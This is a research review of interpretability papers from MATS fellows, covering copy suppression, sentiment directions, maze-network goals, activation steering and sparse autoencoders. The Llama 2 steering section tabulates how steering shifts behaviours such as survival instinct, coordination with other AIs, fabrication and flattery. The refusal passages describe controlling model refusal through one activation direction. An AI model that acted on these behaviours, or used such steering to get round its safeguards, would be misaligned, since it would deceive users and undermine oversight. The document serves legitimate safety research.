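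An absent mentor is harder for scholars to deal with, because they depend on the mentor's goodwill. One scholar in the winter of 2023–24 had a mentor who knew the project only in outline, but got enough help from another scholar and a research manager. A second scholar worked with one mentor who wanted only code and no discussion of the larger question, and the scholar realised too late that their expectations differed. A third, who was remote, had one 20- to 30-minute meeting a week near the end and spent most of it giving updates.

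That is about as long as the weekly meeting that MATS now seems to offer by default, so short meetings alone don't mean a mentor is neglecting a project. A better sign of neglect is a mentor who hears the scholar report progress week after week but never questions an experiment or suggests another. The scholar may not complain, but a research manager who asks for feedback on the mentor every week has a good chance of finding out.

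## What scholars published on circuits and steering

A fellowship paper usually has several authors, and often only some of them are scholars, so judging what MATS produced requires a rule for which papers to credit to it.

### Which papers count

A paper can reasonably be credited to MATS if its authors acknowledge the programme's support or describe the work as part of it, if an author gives MATS as an affiliation, or if MATS lists the paper as a scholar's work. The MATS list is the weakest evidence, because a scholar can be a minor author of a paper that has little to do with the fellowship. A listing without a second source should count only if a listed scholar is a first author.

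This condition excludes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues. MATS lists it under one scholar, Joseph Miller, who is 18th of its 29 authors. Eight of the other authors have mentored for MATS, but the review is a survey of the whole field by many of its established researchers, so it isn't the product of a fellowship.

Six papers on circuits and steering pass. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one attention head in GPT-2 Small. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) examines how language models represent positive and negative feeling. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for goals inside a network that moves through mazes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced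 a steering-vector method called Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made more reliable in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the models' activations, a result they had previewed in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.

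Activation Addition is the hardest paper to attribute to MATS. MATS lists three of its co-authors as scholars, but that isn't enough because the first author, Turner, was a mentor. However, Turner's own website also files the paper under *mats program*. The Llama 2 paper is filed there too, so Turner shares the credit for that one with Hubinger, who is listed as the lead author's mentor in MATS's *Nina Panickssery*.

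| Paper | Stream | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Nanda | Authors credit the summer 2023 programme with funding and mentorship |
| Tigges and colleagues | Nanda | Hollinsworth's affiliation; authors name Nanda as their MATS mentor |
| Arditi and colleagues | Nanda | Authors describe the work as part of his winter 2023–24 stream |
| Mini and colleagues | Turner | Authors state that MATS supported Mini and Grietzer |
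| Turner and colleagues | Turner | MATS's list and Turner's website |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Hubinger, with Turner | MATS's list names four of the six authors as scholars |

The list also leaves people out. MATS's entry for McDougall and colleagues names McDougall and Rushing as scholars but not Conmy, although all three present the project as work they did together in the 2023 programme. Counting scholars from the list alone would give slightly wrong totals.

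### One attention head on ordinary text

Researchers often explain a component of a language model on one narrow task, such as the IOI sentences that ARENA teaches. On that task, earlier researchers had found a few attention heads that lowered the logit of the correct name, which made little sense by itself. McDougall and colleagues studied what one of these heads, in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, does on ordinary web text.

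Their answer is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that a token from the text will come next.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the place where the token appeared before.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" because the word is already in the sentence. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the right answer is also a name that has already appeared, so the head lowers that name's logit too.

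McDougall and colleagues first checked this on text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They found all three steps in 80% of the sample.

They then examined the weights, which don't depend on a choice of examples. One part of an attention head determines where it attends, and another determines what it writes. For each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write after attending to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend while the model was predicting each token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token being predicted. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so the second result could have been a by-product of that design. A comparison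 using only the vectors for reading tokens gave different results, so this is unlikely.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, the researchers deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They measured the damage by KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another, which is zero if the two are identical. Let D₁ be the average divergence from the original model after this partial deletion, and D₂ the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. Then

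share explained = 1 − D₁ / D₂.

The result was 76.9%, so the partial deletion did only 23.1% as much damage as the full one. It rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

This is an unusually complete account of a component in a real language model, but the figure is a little high because the partial deletion keeps the head's actual attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considers most likely to come next. McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head attends to these tokens strongly and when it barely does. They also don't know why such heads form. One possibility is that the head reduces the model's overconfidence, since removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

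The finding partly explains a practical problem with ablation. When researchers remove a component, later ones may compensate, an effect called self-repair, which makes the removed component seem less important than it is. On the IOI task, three heads copy the right name to the output, and the copy-suppressing heads partly counteract them. If a researcher removes the three, there is less copying to suppress. Suppose a suppressing head lowers the logit difference by 2 before the removal and by 0.5 afterwards. It has made up 1.5 of the loss, even though it still works against the right answer. Two heads of this kind accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the experiment. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start copying the name themselves and which the paper explains only in part.

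Rushing had come across copy suppression independently while studying self-repair, so the paper combines two lines of work. He continued studying self-repair with Nanda, and they found that it occurs in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text as well as narrow tasks. But it rarely restores the whole effect, varies a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshoots. The 39% figure therefore describes one task in one small model and isn't a reliable way to correct ablation results elsewhere.

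The mechanism itself has held up better. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies*, Campregher and colleagues (2025) studied heads that favour a fact the model has learned over a false claim in its prompt. They found that these heads suppress copying in general, not just copying of false claims, and that strengthening them could suppress correct facts too. This fits McDougall and colleagues' view that a component that seems to serve one task may have a more general function. However, the heads' behaviour depended on the subject of the prompt, and larger models had more specialised heads.

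### A direction for sentiment

The sentiment project began with a brief from Nanda. Tigges and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models, for a single direction that represents how positive or negative a text is.

They generated short film reviews from a template, using positive words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or negative ones such as "horrible" and "hated". The simplest way to find a sentiment direction is to average the activations at the positive adjectives and subtract the average at the negative ones. They also tried four other methods, including a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity between any two of the directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02.

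Finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it, so Tigges and colleagues did activation patching along that direction only, replacing the sentiment of one review with that of its opposite. The table shows how often this reversed the answer of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains one-sentence film reviews with human ratings.

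| Source of the direction | Answers reversed, template reviews | Answers reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training it to change the model's answer | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Sorting activations into two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Main axis of variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0.6% |

All five directions clearly affect the model's answers on the template reviews. On real reviews, only the first reverses more than a fifth of the answers, and it is the one that researchers trained to reverse answers. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that this method can overfit. However, they trained the direction only on template sentences, so overfitting alone does not explain why it reverses half of the answers on real reviews. The figures support the claim that the model represents sentiment linearly and uses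 that representation. They are weaker evidence that one direction contains nearly all of it.

More surprisingly, while working out which attention heads perform these tasks, Tigges noticed that some heads read sentiment from commas and full stops. The researchers then tested this with stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Patching the whole phrase about a character's taste, including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38% and only the commas by 37%, so the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, mattered about as much as the words before them. The researchers call this the summarization motif. It became stronger with distance. When the phrases ended in full stops and the next sentence followed directly, patching the stops had 0.29 times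 the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 1.15.

They repeated the test with a larger Pythia model on real reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Its initial accuracy was therefore 100%, while guessing would give 50%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the 50 points above chance. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of that margin. Replacing everything at the commas with an average lowered it by 19 points. This suggests most of what the model takes from commas on this task lies along the sentiment direction.

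Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction might be a blend of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility. It cites a 2025 study by Di Palma and colleagues in which linear classifiers could read sentiment from Llama models of several sizes. This supports the claim that sentiment is represented linearly, but the paper argues that a single direction may not capture everything. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event and varies how the sentiment is used, to test whether the differences that the shared direction doesn't explain are more than noise. It still starts from the shared direction, so it refines the 2023 result.

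### Goals in a maze-solving network

Turner's stream started from a different worry, that a system can behave well in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. Mini and colleagues therefore wanted to find a goal inside a network. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes moves to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

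The network's choice was partly predictable. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". At the same walking distance, the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

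About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, though evidently something else too.

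The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value, which often made it head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. When they edited all 11 channels instead, a measure of how likely the network was to take the path to the chosen square rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must also track it in ways the researchers hadn't found.

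In their last experiment, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network was running made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A second vector, meant to attract the network to the top-right corner, worked when added but not when subtracted. If a vector simply represented how strongly the network pursued a goal, both adding and subtracting it should have worked, so the researchers had found useful controls that they didn't fully understand.

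Turner's *mats program* page shows how quickly his stream extended the idea. The maze results appeared in March 2023, followed by a post on steering the language model GPT-2-XL in May and one on Llama 2 in January 2024. The later steering research tests the method on language models, while the claims about the 11 channels seem to rest mainly on the original study.

### Steering Llama 2

Activation Addition computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It takes the difference between their activations and adds it to the activations at the start of a new prompt. Panickssery and colleagues considered this too unreliable, since it didn't work for every behaviour and could depend on the wording of the prompt. Their version, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over hundreds of pairs.

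Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. If **a**⁺ and **a**⁻ are the activations at the final letter in a chosen layer, the steering vector is

**v** = average of (**a**⁺ − **a**⁻) over all pairs.

While the model writes its reply, the researchers replace the activation **a** in that layer with

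**a** + c**v**

at every position after the user's prompt. A positive coefficient c should produce more of the behaviour, and a negative one less.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for the behaviour and the second for the letter, with 1 for A and −1 for B. In one question, answer A shows the behaviour, so the activations are (2, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B, and the difference is (2, 2). In another question, answer B shows the behaviour, so the activations are (2, −1) for B and (0, 1) for A, and the difference is (2, −2). The average of the two differences is (2, 0), which keeps the behaviour and cancels the letter. A single pair would have given a vector that also pushed the model towards one of the letters.

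Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tried steering at every layer, and it worked best around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The table gives results for the larger model at layer 13. Each figure is the average probability, over 50 new questions, of the answer that shows the behaviour. In the last two columns, the model also had written instructions to show the behaviour.

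| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instructions only | Instructions and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring rewards now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
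| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusing | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the vector reduced every behaviour, and adding it increased all but flattery. The vector alone had a larger effect than instructions alone on four of the seven behaviours. The two together worked best on five, which is the most useful result here because it means steering can add to ordinary prompting. The authors accept that better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

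Multiple-choice answers are an artificial test, so the researchers also had GPT-4 rate free-form replies. In the 7-billion model, adding the vector increased most of the behaviours, including flattery, but the average score for refusing stayed at 4.62. Larger coefficients made the text worse, which limits how strong the steering can be. Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by further training, also had a strong effect, and steering after fine-tuning could move three of the seven behaviours further in both directions. But adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less.

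Computing a steering vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor. Panickssery and colleagues used 570 general-knowledge questions to test whether steering harms the model in other ways, and concluded that it made no significant difference. Their figures are less reassuring than that, because each question had two possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would give the right one a probability of 0.5 on average. The larger model gave it 0.63 without steering and 0.57 after the hallucination vector was subtracted, which means it lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Most of the other changes were smaller, and some vectors slightly improved the score, but the effect was not minimal in the worst cases.

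The paper became one of the best-known results of the summer 2023 cohort and won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The association's records list it under Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), Rimsky being Panickssery's former name. Others have since used the method. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for example, applies it at every layer of three Llama 2 models, including the 70-billion-parameter version that the original experiments left out.

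A more serious limitation is that people who use a steering vector may not know what else it changes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy criticise contrastive activation addition for this in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They used sparse autoencoders to measure a vector's effects. Chalnev and Siu were MATS scholars too, so a later group of scholars was correcting the work of an earlier one.

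Research on refusal has run into a similar complication. Arditi and colleagues found their single direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. These directions differ, though those for refusals based on safety or content policy are more like each other than like those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Yet steering with any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing harmless requests. One direction may therefore be enough to predict how steering affects refusal, but it is too simple a description of how the models represent refusal.

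## What scholars published on sparse autoencoders, and the tools they built

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from a model's activations alone, and the researcher then works out what each direction stands for. To compute a steering vector, by contrast, the researcher has to choose a behaviour in advance. Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2023 paper MATS still features on its home page, found that SAE directions scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than those from other methods. Over the next two years, fellows applied SAEs to new parts of language models, found serious faults in the SAEs and proposed fixes.

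### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations **a** and computes a strength for each of m directions. The decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

**f** = ReLU(**Ea** + **b₁**)

**â** = **Df** + **b₂**

Training sets the matrices **E** and **D** and the constant vectors **b₁** and **b₂**. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of **D** are the directions **d₁** to **dₘ**, so **â** is the sum f₁**d₁** + … + fₘ**dₘ** from the superposition hypothesis, plus a constant vector. Researchers call the SAE's m units latents, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features the model represents.

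Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero and is weighted by λ.

In the earlier example, two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the SAE has found these directions and its encoder measures the activations along each one. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then **a** = (1, 0) and the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0). The reconstruction error is therefore 0, and with λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

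However, a slightly wrong answer has a lower loss. If the first latent has strength s instead of 1, the loss is (1 − s)² + 0.1s, which reaches its minimum of 0.0975 at s = 0.95. So the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. Later designs avoid this. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each token. JumpReLU SAEs set strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

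Researchers usually judge an SAE by how many latents are active at once, on average, and by how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A common measure of the second is

loss recovered = 1 − (L(SAE) − L(model)) / (L(zero) − L(model)),

where L is the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction, with its own activations, or with zeros in their place. High scores are easier to get than they look, because zeros do a lot of damage. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, report an SAE for GPT-2 Small that recovers 91.5% of the loss by this measure, but only 87.6% if average activations take the place of the zeros.

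### Why SAEs suited short projects

Training an SAE took little enough compute that a scholar could do it. For *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with up to 24,576 latents. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the largest SAE had about 2 × 768 × 24,576 ≈ 38 million weights, less than a third as many as the model itself. They trained it on one billion tokens, using activations from a single layer. Some later projects didn't need to train SAEs, because in August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer of its open Gemma 2 models.

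Scholars also had many variations to try. They could apply SAEs to a part of the model that others had neglected, or change the activation function, the penalty or the number of latents and compare the result with existing SAEs on the same measures. These comparisons gave beginners a clearer score to improve than most research questions do.

There is good evidence that the papers below came out of fellowships, though it is weaker for some. Three acknowledge MATS and one LASR Labs. The transcoder paper doesn't mention MATS, but MATS lists it, Nanda counts it among his scholars' work, and both lead authors had funding from AI Safety Support, which paid MATS's grants. Leask and Bussmann's 2025 paper doesn't credit MATS either, but they had just worked together on BatchTopK in the programme, so the paper probably came from the same fellowship.

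### What attention heads do

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) followed a suggestion from Nanda and trained an SAE for each of the 12 attention layers in GPT-2 Small. They trained each SAE on the outputs of all the heads in its layer together, because several heads can contribute to one feature. They could then calculate how much of a latent's direction came from each head.

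The SAEs recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, relative to replacing the activations with zeros, with at most 21 latents active on average. Kissane and Krzyzanowski examined 30 random latents in each layer and found an interpretable pattern in 80% overall, with a range of 60% to 97% across layers. These are personal judgements of small samples, so the differences between layers may not mean much.

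They then looked at the ten latents most closely associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten seemed related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads have more than one role. To check this without SAEs, they chose a head in layer 10 whose latents concerned two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses. Ablating it reduced performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in the layer did.

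The same approach, forming a hypothesis with SAEs and testing it with other methods, also answered a question about the IOI circuit. Earlier researchers knew that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal contains. Three latents in layer 5 suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and" in a phrase such as "John and Mary". Kissane and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from altered prompts. They changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with 43% when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside".

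They also found that one of two seemingly redundant induction heads in layer 5 specialises in longer repeats. The latents for this head responded mainly when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. When the researchers shortened such repeats to a single token, the head's average attention to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

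### Transcoders

An SAE can show which features are present before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one set into the other. Each feature usually depends on a large number of neurons, which makes the circuit hard to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a sparse replacement for the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input **x** and has to predict its output:

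loss = ‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output and the z's are the strengths of its latents.

Connections between transcoders in different layers are easy to calculate. If an earlier latent has strength z and decoder direction **d**, and a later latent has encoder vector **e**, then the earlier one contributes

z × (**d** · **e**)

to the later one at the same token. The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.4, for example, a strength of 3 contributes 1.2 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing, whatever the text. Activation patching, by contrast, measures a connection only on the prompts that the researcher tries.

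Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder latents are harder to interpret than SAE latents. They mixed 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and judged them without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's, so there was no sign that the transcoder's were harder. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity. The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used it for both.

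In a more demanding test, the researchers tried to work out what a latent responds to without seeing any text that activated it. They traced one latent's inputs back to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons between academic citations. The hidden examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The test is convincing because the researchers could not look for a circuit that matched an explanation they already had.

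Their results on a known circuit were more mixed. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. The researchers removed all but the most important units from one MLP. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder latents preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. But performance dropped sharply when the 24th latent was added, and even the whole transcoder was less accurate than the original model. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

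In August 2025, Nanda called this the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's well-known work. But Dunefsky and colleagues credit two other groups with proposing the idea under different names, without exploring it in detail.

### How a model recognises what it knows

Language models often invent facts about unfamiliar people and things. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish known from unknown names. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

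For each latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs, they calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

and the reverse to find latents for unknown names. They then chose the latents with the highest minimum score across the four types. A latent that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth therefore loses to one that scores 0.6 on all four. The best latent for known names in the smaller model responded to "Michael Jordan", and the best one for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan".

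Ferrando and colleagues used these latents' directions as steering vectors. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model refuse to answer almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and adding the "known" direction reduced them slightly. The "unknown" direction also weakened certain heads' attention to the name during factual recall. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

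The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had no chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing way of recognising names to decide when to refuse. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

The steering was strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the model's usual activations. The researchers also steered with random latents at the same strength for comparison, so the result isn't just a general effect of disturbing the model. But this doesn't show that they needed an SAE, because they had already labelled the names as known or unknown and could have trained a linear probe to look for the same distinction.

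They also found a latent that helps predict wrong answers before the model gives them. Its AUC was 0.732, so it was useful but far from reliable.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE latent can look easy to interpret and still fail without warning. Four LASR Labs participants, mentored by Joseph Bloom, co-led the work. They studied latents that seem to detect a token's first letter, because the correct letter is always known.

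One Gemma Scope latent responds to most tokens that begin with S, but not to "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", carries the first-letter information instead, a pattern the researchers call feature absorption. The second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the second latent's direction, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

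The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. The model represents "short" as **p** + **c**. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A second SAE could instead use a single latent whose direction has length 1 and points along **p** + **c**. This latent needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct "short" perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

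Chanin and colleagues showed the same effect in a toy model with four features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features appear only together with the common one, and the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present. On the assumptions above, absorption lowers the average penalty for these two features from (0.20 + 0.05 × 2)λ = 0.30λ to (0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41)λ ≈ 0.27λ.

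They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones. SAEs with more latents, or with fewer active at a time, had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes over. It also doesn't work in the model's last layers, where attention has already moved the first letter's information to another token.

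None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched an ordinary linear probe at recognising first letters. Failing to recognise that "short" starts with S is harmless, but a latent for deceptive behaviour that misses some kinds of deception would be dangerous, especially if it worked on every example the researcher had checked.

### No single correct dictionary

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a complete list of a model's true features, which could not be broken down further. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

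The researchers first added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction had contributed something new, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated information already there. Cosine similarity predicted the effect fairly well, so they counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 were new compared with the smallest. Small SAEs therefore leave out whole features, in this case including one that responded to "make sure".

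A problem with large SAEs is that many of their latents represent combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine can have a latent for every combination, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE, although its latents contain no new information.

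The researchers took such combinations apart with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

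The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts it found leave out a lot, and they may not be basic units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that works best for the task. They didn't test the largest SAEs, but their results give little reason to expect that size alone would solve the problem.

### Two repairs

A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, although some tokens carry much more information than others. Bussmann and colleagues addressed this with BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch. With n tokens in the batch, the SAE keeps the n × k largest strengths, so the number of latents can vary from token to token.

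For example, suppose k = 2, the first token's latents have strengths 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the second token's have strengths 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across both tokens (5, 4, 3 and 2), so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, the SAE uses a fixed threshold so its output for one token doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

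The number of active latents in BatchTopK SAEs varied from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. In the main comparisons on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, they reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs. They also beat JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, they had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU SAEs, but they damaged the model's predictions less only in the sparsest setting. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the latents, but expected them to be much like those of TopK SAEs.

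Matryoshka SAEs are a more direct response to absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) trains several SAEs of increasing size, nested like Russian dolls. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest group contains only the latent for "starts with S". If it is active at strength 1 on **p** + **c**, the squared error is 1, because only **c** is missing. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Turning the latent off now increases the error, and the latent for "short" can specialise in **c**.

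Matryoshka SAEs did fairly well on *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes feature absorption, probing and the removal of unwanted knowledge. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they had much less absorption and splitting than other designs on Gemma 2 2B, with competitive reconstruction. However, they take more computation to train, and two training runs may still produce different latents, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to treat the latents as the model's real features.

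### The tools

These projects relied on a small set of shared tools, several of which fellows built or maintained.

| Tool | What it lets a researcher do | Connection with fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Read and change a model's activations | Bloom formerly maintained it |
| SAELens | Train SAEs and analyse existing ones | Bloom, Tigges and Chanin are its named authors |
| SAE Visualizer | Make pages that show what activates each latent | McDougall wrote it |
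| Neuronpedia | Browse such pages online | Fellows have published and studied SAEs there |
| SAEBench | Compare SAE designs on the same tests | Nanda helped supervise it |

Chanin and colleagues used the SAELens library for their toy model, and Dunefsky and Chlenski asked Bloom for advice on extending the library. Sharing a library saves each new group weeks of writing and checking its own training code, which matters when the research phase lasts only 10 to 12 weeks.

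Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin, helps researchers form hypotheses about latents faster. Each latent's page shows the text that activates it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Lin added Kissane and colleagues' SAEs to the site while they were still working on the IOI circuit, which they say helped them interpret the latents quickly. The site also hosts the results of *SAEBench*.

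Bloom's career connects many of these projects. MATS records that Nanda mentored him in the winter of 2023–24. Bloom trained the Gemma SAE for Kissane and colleagues, and became a mentor at LASR Labs within a year. By 2026 he led the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute and no longer maintained TransformerLens. SAELens has three named authors, which helps because research software can go unmaintained when its main author moves on.

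### SAEs against simpler methods

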